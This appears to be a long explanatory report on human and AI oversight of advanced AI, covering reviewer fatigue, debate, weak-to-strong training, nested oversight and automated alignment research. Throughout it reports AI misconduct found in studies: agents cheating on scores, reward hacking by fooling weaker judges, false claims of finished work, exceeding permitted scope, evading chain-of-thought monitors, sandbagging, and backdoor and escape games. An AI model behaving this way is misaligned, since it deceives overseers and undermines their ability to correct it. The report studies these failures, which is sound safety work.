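Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the effect on much larger samples. Participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then solved three more alone. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these three and the others solved 74%, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants probably exaggerated the gap. After they fixed this, the figures were 71% and 77%. People who had asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The session took about 15 minutes and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the experiment shows people practising less and giving up sooner, rather than experts losing skill over years.

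There is decent evidence that people who hand a task to AI fail to learn it, and weak evidence that established experts who do so forget it. The first problem matters more for directing a superintelligence over the long term, because after ten or twenty years of staff turnover, most of its operators would have learned their work while using AI.

### How oversight could wear down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use these findings to argue against treating human oversight as a simple safeguard. They say that long use of automation weakens the attention, judgement and task knowledge needed to supervise an agent, because the supervisor approves work instead of doing it. Companies then give the agents more autonomy, which leaves supervisors with more to review and less practice.

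They also describe how reviewers' fatigue can feed back into training. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. Suppose an agent can present a risky plan either in a candid version that lists the risks or in a smooth summary that omits them. Tired reviewers approve the candid version 80% of the time and the summary 97% of the time. Training that counts approvals as successes will favour the summary, even if nobody intends this, which makes the next review easier to skip. A capable system might also learn which failures its reviewers rarely inspect.

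Researchers have documented parts of this process, such as people preferring AI systems that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues have not measured the full loop and present it only as a possibility. Developers could weaken the loop by leaving routine approvals out of training or by checking them against careful reviews. The paper notes that some developers now rely more on feedback from AI systems than from people. This would also weaken the loop, but it would remove a human correction.

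Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before the agents change again. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people do adapt to some extent, but it is unknown whether this helps them catch the errors that matter.

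### What helps

Mackworth tried the simplest remedy, letting people rest. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off kept up their early performance. Rotation is easy and probably worth doing everywhere, but it only reduces fatigue. The Claude Code testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so perfectly rested testers would still have missed most of them.

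Feedback can also help people stay vigilant. The performance of Mackworth's volunteers did not decline in the same way when he told them about each hit and miss. When real errors are rare, planted test cases can supply that feedback. In a 2007 follow-up to the study of rare items, Wolfe and colleagues gave searchers short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, with feedback on every answer. The searchers then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again, though they also raised more false alarms. An operator can likewise plant errors in an AI system's output and take reviewers who miss them off duty.

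Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's is meant to stop them from anchoring on its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other designs, which made people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but did not eliminate it. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so a firm that listens to its users may remove them. Reviewers who have to work out every answer themselves also save little time by using the machine.

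Aviation research gives some support for regular practice without automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and working out which instrument had failed. Operators of a superintelligence would mostly be thinking rather than steering, so they would need to practise diagnosis above all. Practice would not help with tasks that no human has ever been able to do, because operators would have no skill to maintain.

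Another approach is to review very few decisions, but at length. In a design called a human in the counterfactual loop, the system randomly selects a small fraction of decisions for a person to review, and that person may spend days on each one. For the rest, the system predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. Because it has no advance information about which decisions will be selected, it has to make honest predictions about a careful reviewer rather than a tired one.

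The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. It would avoid approval fatigue and keep the reviewer in practice, but the sample would catch few errors. If the company reviewed 1% of its 365,000 decisions and one decision in 10,000 contained a serious error, there would be a 69% chance that it reviewed none of the 36 or so bad decisions in ten years. Nearly all the protection comes from the predictions, so the design requires a system that predicts people well and does not try to deceive them.

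Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining such measures. They point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and later audits still work when a reviewer's judgement has slipped, whereas a prompt to think harder may not.

### Signs that supervision has become a formality

A high approval rate is ambiguous, because a reviewer who approves 97% of requests may be careless or may be supervising a very good system. An assessor can learn more from how the reviewer works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, reviews that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complicated, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The number of decisions also matters, because a person who approves 100 in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

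The assessor should also ask what the reviewer could do about a bad decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person in the process has no value by itself. It is a bad sign if nobody can name a recent case where a reviewer stopped something important, or if reviewers lose pay or standing for slowing the work down.

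The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors for them to find. If a reviewer catches 29 in a row, we can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than a tenth of errors of that kind. But managers may use the results to punish people, and reviewers may learn to recognize planted errors. The harder problem is that people can only plant mistakes they can think of, so a reviewer might catch all of them and still miss the mistakes of a more capable system.

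### Why flying became safer

Airliners became safer as they became more automated, which is evidence against the claim that automation badly wears down the people supervising it. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torres, 2024) puts the worldwide risk of death at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a nearly fortyfold improvement.

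Better engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control explain part of this, but automation also helped. It can make the system safer even while making the crew worse at monitoring. If an autopilot fails a tenth as often as the one it replaced, and its crew misses three times as many of the failures, the risk of a missed failure still falls by 70%. This is the best argument against reading too much into the laboratory studies, and it also applies to AI agents, since a mediocre supervisor may be good enough for an agent that rarely fails.

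Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and each one tests the equipment, so they know how rarely it fails. Flight recorders preserve data from crashes, and pilots report near misses in confidence. The technology also changed slowly, with decades between the first autopilots and the first computer-controlled airliners. Pilots still train for each type of aircraft and return to the simulator regularly. They can usually tell what the automation should be doing. An autopilot holds a height and a heading that the pilots chose, and they can check it against other instruments, switch it off and fly the aircraft themselves.

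People have died when these conditions lapsed. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The confused crew stalled an aircraft they could still have flown, and all 228 people on board died. Boeing later added software to its 737 MAX that could push the nose down, but did not mention the software in the pilots' manuals. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

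AI developers replace their models every few months, so operators have little time to learn how each one fails. A developer could upgrade more slowly, share reports of near misses and rehearse emergencies in simulation. But if a model were far better than its operators at deciding what it should do, the developer could not give them the kind of understanding that pilots have of what their aircraft should be doing.

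## Whether people can check work they could not do themselves

Operators who don't know what a superintelligence should be doing may still be able to supervise it, because people can sometimes confirm that an answer is right even when they couldn't have found it themselves. Scalable oversight methods try to extend this ability so that a weaker overseer can reliably judge a stronger system.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

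Suppose a driver wants a route that visits each of 50 towns exactly once and returns to the start. In the worst case, every known method of finding such a route takes time that grows exponentially with the number of towns, but checking a proposed route takes a few minutes with a map. Computer scientists use P for the problems a computer can solve quickly and NP for the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most believe some NP problems are not in P, although nobody has proved it.

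The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. People can check it without following its 17 million lines, as long as they make sure that the checking program works and that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis.

Suppose a superintelligence recommends that a government let automated systems run the national electricity grid for thirty years, because blackouts would become rarer and power cheaper. The government's advisers can check the arithmetic and the figures on past blackouts. They can't check a prediction about year 25 until that year arrives, and they may disagree about how much cheap power is worth if people in the country lose the ability to run the grid themselves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists several reasons why people may be unable to judge a result, including technical difficulty,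 complexity and delayed effects, all of which apply to the grid recommendation.

A recommendation also differs from the driver's route in that it can leave out the best reason to reject it. The route and the map contain everything needed to check the route, but the advisers could verify every sentence of a recommendation and still miss the problem.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving a second AI system an incentive to point out such omissions. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system said the most useful true things. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. After training, people can use the answers without running the debates.

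"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to compare every destination in the world, because each debater looks for the strongest objection to the other's suggestion. The debate follows one line of argument until it reaches a point that the traveller, as judge, can settle.

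The theory behind this builds on the complexity classes P and NP. Let *H* be a quick procedure that the judge can carry out without mistakes. Alone, the judge can answer only the questions *q* that *H*(*q*) settles, which corresponds to P. If Alice may supply evidence *x*, the judge can settle any question of the form "is there an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true?", which corresponds to NP. If Bob may reply with *y*, the question becomes whether there is an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every *y*. Each further exchange adds another layer. With enough exchanges and perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it.

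In Christiano's example, an AI counts the primes up to 8,000 and makes a single mistake, which a random spot check would almost always miss. In a debate, an opponent can help the judge find it. Alice, who defends the count, must also state how many primes there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. After 13 halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

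All this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. The claim is clearly false when the decisive fact can't be checked. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. In their first, small test, a weak image classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% without debate and 88.9% when two debating systems chose the pixels, though the debaters couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like.

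### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues instead started from ordinary reward modelling. People rate an AI agent's results, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent is trained to earn high predicted ratings. This works only if people can judge the results. In the recursive version, people first train a simple agent this way, then use it to help them judge a more capable agent, which in turn helps them judge the next.

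Their example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can check the helpers' work directly. The scheme depends on being able, at every level, to break down judging a result into jobs simpler than producing it.

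It can fail if people forget to assign one of the jobs. For the grid recommendation, one helper might check the costs, another the security of the software and a third the legal position. If nobody assigns a helper to check whether the country could take the grid back, training does not reward the agent for keeping that possible. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of jobs and another look for gaps, an arrangement similar to debate. They also leave open whether small mistakes by the early helpers would grow into larger ones or die out. As the chain gets longer, people do a smaller share of the evaluation themselves and have to trust the helpers for the rest.

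### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Another idea is to accept that the overseer will make mistakes and hope that the stronger system learns the intended behavior anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with two language models, since nobody had a superhuman one to supervise. They trained a weak model on a task, used it to label new examples, and trained a strong model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They then compared the strong model with a copy trained on the correct answers.

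Researchers report the result as the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on correct answers scores 90%, and the strong model trained on weak labels scores 75%, the weak labels have recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what operators would need.

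A student model trained to reproduce its teacher's labels can, surprisingly, do better than the teacher. One reason is that a strong model has already learned much about the task and uses the labels mostly to identify which task is wanted. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies another reason in a simple mathematical setting. A student that sees a limited number of labels can't copy the teacher exactly, so it doesn't necessarily copy all the teacher's mistakes.

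Neither reason helps much if the mistakes follow a pattern. A superintelligence would probably be very good at predicting human misconceptions, and training that rewards agreement with people could teach it to repeat them. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that confidently wrong labels are especially damaging when the model trained on them encounters unfamiliar kinds of examples, as a system in use for decades certainly would.

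In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap in predicting which chat answers people prefer. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which recovered 97% in five days. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model in Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to work out the correct answers. The researchers could tell this was cheating because they had the answers themselves.

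### A formula for nested oversight

Recursive schemes raise the question of how large a capability gap people can cross, and whether several small steps are safer than one big one. Engels and colleagues tried to put numbers on this with their chess rating formula. If *E_G* is the overseer's rating and *E_H* the system's, the overseer's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E_H* − *E_G*)/400)).

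Engels and colleagues model how a system's rating at a particular oversight task depends on its general ability, which they measure by its rating on a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. Below some level of general ability, a system can't do the task at all and its task rating is flat. Above that level, the task rating rises in a straight line until further ability makes no difference, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe. The slope of the line is how much the task rating rises with each gain in general ability.

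Researchers had language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy before it eliminates them. In Debate, a judge hears two debaters and picks an answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful feature in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens. Greater general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent in every game except Backdoor Code, where more able attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked but did not hide them better.

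In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point at the task for both sides. Let *A* be the overseer's advantage at the task when both sides have the same general ability. With *n* equal steps, the model being overseen is ahead of its overseer at the task by 400/*n* − *A* points at each step, and the overall chance of success is the chance for one step raised to the power *n*.

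| Number of steps | Success with no advantage | Success with a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier but add more contests that the overseer must win. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, even a tiny step is close to a coin toss, so adding steps lowers the overall chance of success. With an advantage of 400 points, splitting the gap into two steps raises the chance of winning each contest from 50% to 76%, which gives a 58% chance of winning both. Using four steps raises the chance for each to only 85%, and the overall chance falls to about 52%. To reach 99% overall, the overseer would need an advantage of about 1,100 points, even with the best number of steps.

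Engels and colleagues used the slopes from their games to estimate that nested oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get right by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates fall as the gap grows.

These are predictions from fitted lines, since the researchers did not train a chain of models in which each one supervised the next. The models were only following instructions to deceive, and winning a game of Mafia doesn't make the next model trustworthy. The more durable lesson is to look for tasks in which the overseer has a built-in advantage, as a proof checker does, because without that advantage a longer chain of helpers makes things worse.

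Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. Engels and colleagues define a control half-life as the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. If developers have a 94% chance of keeping control through each generation, and a new generation arrives every six months, the half-life is less than six years.

### The debate experiments of 2026

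In early tests, debate often helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so some of the benefit may have come from the debaters telling the judge what it said. When the judge could see everything, debate helped less or not at all. Three studies from 2026 help explain when debate works.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) looked at debate as a source of reward labels, the verdicts of right or wrong that developers use to train a model. It used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer argued its case with no critic, an arrangement called consultancy.

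The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points with simpler instructions. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong ones. The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in these pairs also largely stopped checking solutions themselves when they had a critic, which resembles automation bias in people. In one pair, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

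A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. Leaving out rebuttals would make debate less expensive, but the result doesn't support the theory that each round of debate lets the judge settle harder questions. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Labels matter only if they train better models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers trained a model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge and no access to the correct answers. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained to attack the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers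 trained on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the first figure and the last.

When critiques could be any length, the critic learned to write long ones, which persuaded the judge almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words solved this but left less room for subtle objections. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit its judge unless the designers restrict it, and they found the right restrictions by trial and error. A developer without the correct answers would have had trouble noticing the problem.

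Neither study used human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people who were not experts in the subjects. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic airliners. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change (*p* = 0.028). When a single AI argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant.

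The 507 people were divided among five versions of the experiment, and the percentages for the main debate result match 38 correct answers out of 92 at the start and 53 at the end. With so few people, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two options. The participants started below 50% partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct such beliefs, but it only weakly supports the claim that debate makes people reliable judges.

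Several other effects were not significant:

- People who read a debate on one question and then answered a related one were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before.
- Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, but this did not survive correction for multiple tests. The discussion itself added nothing.
- People who had been less confident beforehand seemed to gain more.

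Combining individual answers by vote did produce a significant gain in accuracy, from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident people's votes counted for more. Among people who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74% were right. Operators could therefore act only on confident verdicts, although a persuasive enough system might learn to make people confident in wrong answers too.

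Weaker AI judges mostly did not gain from a debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The better models already knew most of the answers and had little to learn from one. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold particular beliefs, only some improved. The paper's title therefore suggests a sharper contrast between people and AI judges than these results show.

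### Allowing for the checker's mistakes

The theory of debate assumes a judge who applies *H* perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) drops this assumption. In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In the paper's version, the verifier is a person with limited time who sometimes gets a check wrong.

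Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check performed incorrectly, so its chance of passing a check is at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person rejects a claim after one failure and accepts it only after it has passed enough checks to bring the product of these probabilities below a chosen limit. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail by mistake. If the AI answers adequately with probability *a*, a true claim passes *n* checks with a probability of at least (*ac*)ⁿ.

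One of their examples is a claim about the product of two large tables of numbers. Someone who redoes the whole multiplication and gets it right 93.8% of the time may accept a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time. A quicker random test multiplies both sides of the claim by a column of randomly chosen zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time. Someone who carries out 99% of these tests correctly would accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time after five of them. If the AI also answers adequately 99% of the time, a correct answer would pass all five at least 90% of the time. Several easy but weak checks can therefore be safer than one hard check.

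This works because a wrong product fails a random test so often. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule in which a single clash might break only one of 100 requirements, so a random check would find it one time in 100. A person who makes a mistake on one check in 100 would need 302 random checks to get the risk of accepting the bad schedule below 5%. A sound schedule would then be guaranteed only about a 5% chance of passing them all. Checking each requirement once would be better, but that is impossible when the list is enormous or nobody can write it down.

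A thirty-year plan with one fatal flaw is more like the schedule than the table of numbers. A critic who knows where to look has the best chance of finding the flaw. Random checks can't provide such a critic, but debate is meant to.

The reliability figures in the example with the tables are assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure only with AI systems taking the human's role. In earlier work they review, people who judged single steps of an argument in isolation disagreed widely and reached unreliable verdicts overall. Zhang and colleagues also exclude statements with no definite truth value, which rules out many questions a government would ask.

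### From short questions to thirty-year decisions

Human accuracy of 57.6% may matter less than it seems if judges' mistakes are random. Debate is mainly a way to train honest systems, so operators would not have to judge every decision themselves. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over many thousands of training examples, and weak-to-strong experiments show that a model can end up better than its labels. But Kenton and colleagues' model learned to cause the mistakes that were not random.

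Using debate to review live decisions would help operators, but not enough. Suppose the two reviewers of the company's 100 dangerous decisions made errors as often as the people in Carro's study, and their errors were unrelated. If one of the 100 decisions were bad, the chance of catching it would be about 71% at the accuracy people had before the debate and 84% at their accuracy afterwards, still short of the 99% target. Trained specialists with more time might do much better, but they would also face harder questions and a far more able debater.

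The studies' reliance on questions with known answers also makes their results harder to apply. Because they knew the answers, Kenton and colleagues could see that accuracy was falling while reward rose, and could adjust the word limit until debate worked. Operators who train a system to give thirty-year advice would see only the rising reward. They could tune their methods on questions with known answers and hope that the settings carry over, but none of the studies tests whether they do. Elasky and colleagues explicitly leave this open even for tasks such as designing an experiment.

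Directing an AI over time also takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that most work in the field deals with single exchanges. Their own method handles longer sequences, but it limits the average rate of harm, which is not enough if a single error cannot be undone.

Some parts of a long-range recommendation are more like the questions in these experiments. Critics can challenge the claim that automated grids have had fewer blackouts, and programs can test whether the software meets an exact specification. Debate may also bring out a consideration that the advisers missed, which might be its most useful contribution. But the recommendation also depends on a forecast that nobody can yet check and a choice between values on which people differ. On such questions, a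 dishonest debater has many ways to build an argument so tangled that its opponent can't show the judge where it goes wrong. Theorists have proposed forms of debate to reduce this risk, but nobody has tested them on decisions of this kind.

The government could turn some of the forecast into shorter questions. It could let the system run one region's grid for a year, keep the old control rooms staffed, and require the system to predict the number of blackouts in advance. Its advisers could then check the results before extending the scheme. This is probably the best way to use the evidence from short questions, but it covers only failures that show up early and in one region, so a system that was waiting for control of the whole grid would pass every trial.

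## Whether AI systems can do the checking on people's behalf

When people cannot judge an AI system's work themselves, they can ask other AI systems to judge it. The leading AI companies plan to rely on this for their own products. Each generation of AI would help to align the next (get it to pursue the aims people intend) and to assess whether this had worked. People would read the results and decide what to release.

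The companies have already automated much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which does well-specified research tasks for a human supervisor, including some that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, expects that an AI system will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself without human help by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

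### From Agent N to Agent N+1

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the plan as a chain of AI systems, each helping to align and assess the next. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and criticize the plan, but they base their description on its supporters' proposals. Agent N and human researchers look for ways to align a more capable successor, Agent N+1. They then write a safety assessment, which gives an overall estimate of how likely Agent N+1 is to be safe and the evidence for it. Safe here means not scheming, or not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the company puts Agent N+1 to work, partly on assessing Agent N+2. Supporters hope that if each successor is only slightly more capable, the agent before it will still be able to align it.

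People decide less at each stage:

| Stage | What the agents do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Write code, run experiments | Whether Agent 0 is scheming |
| Early | Improve scores on alignment tests, build test environments, monitor other models | What to research, what the results imply outside the laboratory, whether the evidence as a whole is enough |
| Late | Invent new methods and measures, propose research directions, write more and more of the safety assessment | Where the resources go, whether to accept the agents' assessment |

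In the late stage, once agents outperform people at every relevant task, the agents take over primary responsibility for the research. People then resemble a funding body that reads reports on the research it funds.

The companies are still in the early stage. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic tested judgement more directly. It asked Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in the wrong direction. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments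 when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

### How honest agents could produce a wrong assessment

A scheming Agent 0 could sabotage everything that follows, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain could fail even if every agent were trying to help.

They distinguish crisp research tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the answer is right, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. People can still supervise many fuzzy tasks, such as checking whether a picture contains a bus. But human judgement is systematically flawed on some of them, and they argue that a safety assessment depends on at least two of these. The first is judging how much substitute measurements reveal, such as a system's answers on an honesty test, because researchers can't give a powerful system the chance to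 do serious harm and wait to see what happens. The second is combining many uncertain results into a single estimate.

Human scientists have made large mistakes in such judgements too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could correct their error through later work, but a company that relies on an overoptimistic safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, so the assessment has to be right the first time.

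Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research, partly because of how developers train the agents. If reviewers can recognise 90 out of 100 kinds of error, training that rewards their approval will tend to remove those 90. The reviewers will then find nothing wrong with work that still contains the other ten, and their approval will be weaker evidence of its quality than it was before training.

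Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A reviewer who knew about this problem could easily fix it, but models can also detect much subtler clues about who wrote a text. Another AI system might be better than a person at spotting these clues, so the risk of such mistakes is a reason to use AI reviewers as well as to distrust research done by AI agents.

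That remedy would not help with arguments that people cannot follow. A proof that some training method is safe for a superintelligence might depend on concepts no human has, or on patterns an AI has learned from far more data than anyone could read. Human reviewers would then have to take it on trust. The volume of research would also cause rushed reviewers to miss more. Anthropic has found that human code review is a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code. And once agents invent the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that tries to score better on it.

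Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often AI and human researchers make such errors, and they say only that AI research could turn out worse after review. The argument about training is still strong, because it doesn't assume bad intentions and applies to any developer that rewards agents for work that looks right.

### Ten reports and one method

Their most important point is that the evidence may be correlated. They imagine Agent N writing ten research papers, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. The papers might all rely on the same theory of how AI systems acquire their personalities, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

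Suppose each report has a 10% chance of clearing a scheming agent and always clears an honest one. Suppose also that, before reading any reports, the assessors think there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Agent N+1 then gets ten clean reports.

| Where the errors come from | Chance that a scheming agent gets ten clean reports | Chance that Agent N+1 is scheming after all |
|---|---|---|
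| Ten unrelated methods | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
| Two methods, five reports each | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 400 |
| One shared method | 1 in 10 | 1 in 41 |

If the ten reports all rely on the same method, they provide no more evidence than one report. An assessor who wrongly treated them as independent would underestimate the probability that the agent is scheming by a factor of a billion, even if each report stated its own uncertainty correctly.

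A shared method does less harm when each report covers a different danger and a single mistake is enough to let one through. If each of ten reports has a 10% chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 65% when the errors are unrelated, but 10% when they all come from the same source. Assessors therefore need to know how the overall conclusion depends on the reports as well as how the reports' errors are related. Agents that share weights and training data can make the same mistakes for many reasons, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that some connections will be unknown. A group of papers can even depend on a common assumption when no two of them seem related.

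Debate and nested oversight do not solve this, because neither has a good way to combine the answers to smaller questions when the errors in those answers are related. The company could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers for people to study closely, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### How reliable the checkers are

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests as evidence that current models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have superseded both. OpenAI later tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result shows that the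 old rates are a poor guide to the next model, but because the test was different, it doesn't show that false claims of success have disappeared.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. But Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The drop in flags is therefore weaker evidence of better behaviour than it would have been for the older model. OpenAI later added to the card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

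Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could still be nearly 100 in every million, and it includes only the attempts that monitors detected. Anthropic also said that reliably identifying the most worrying behaviour before release remains hard, and called this "unsettled science".

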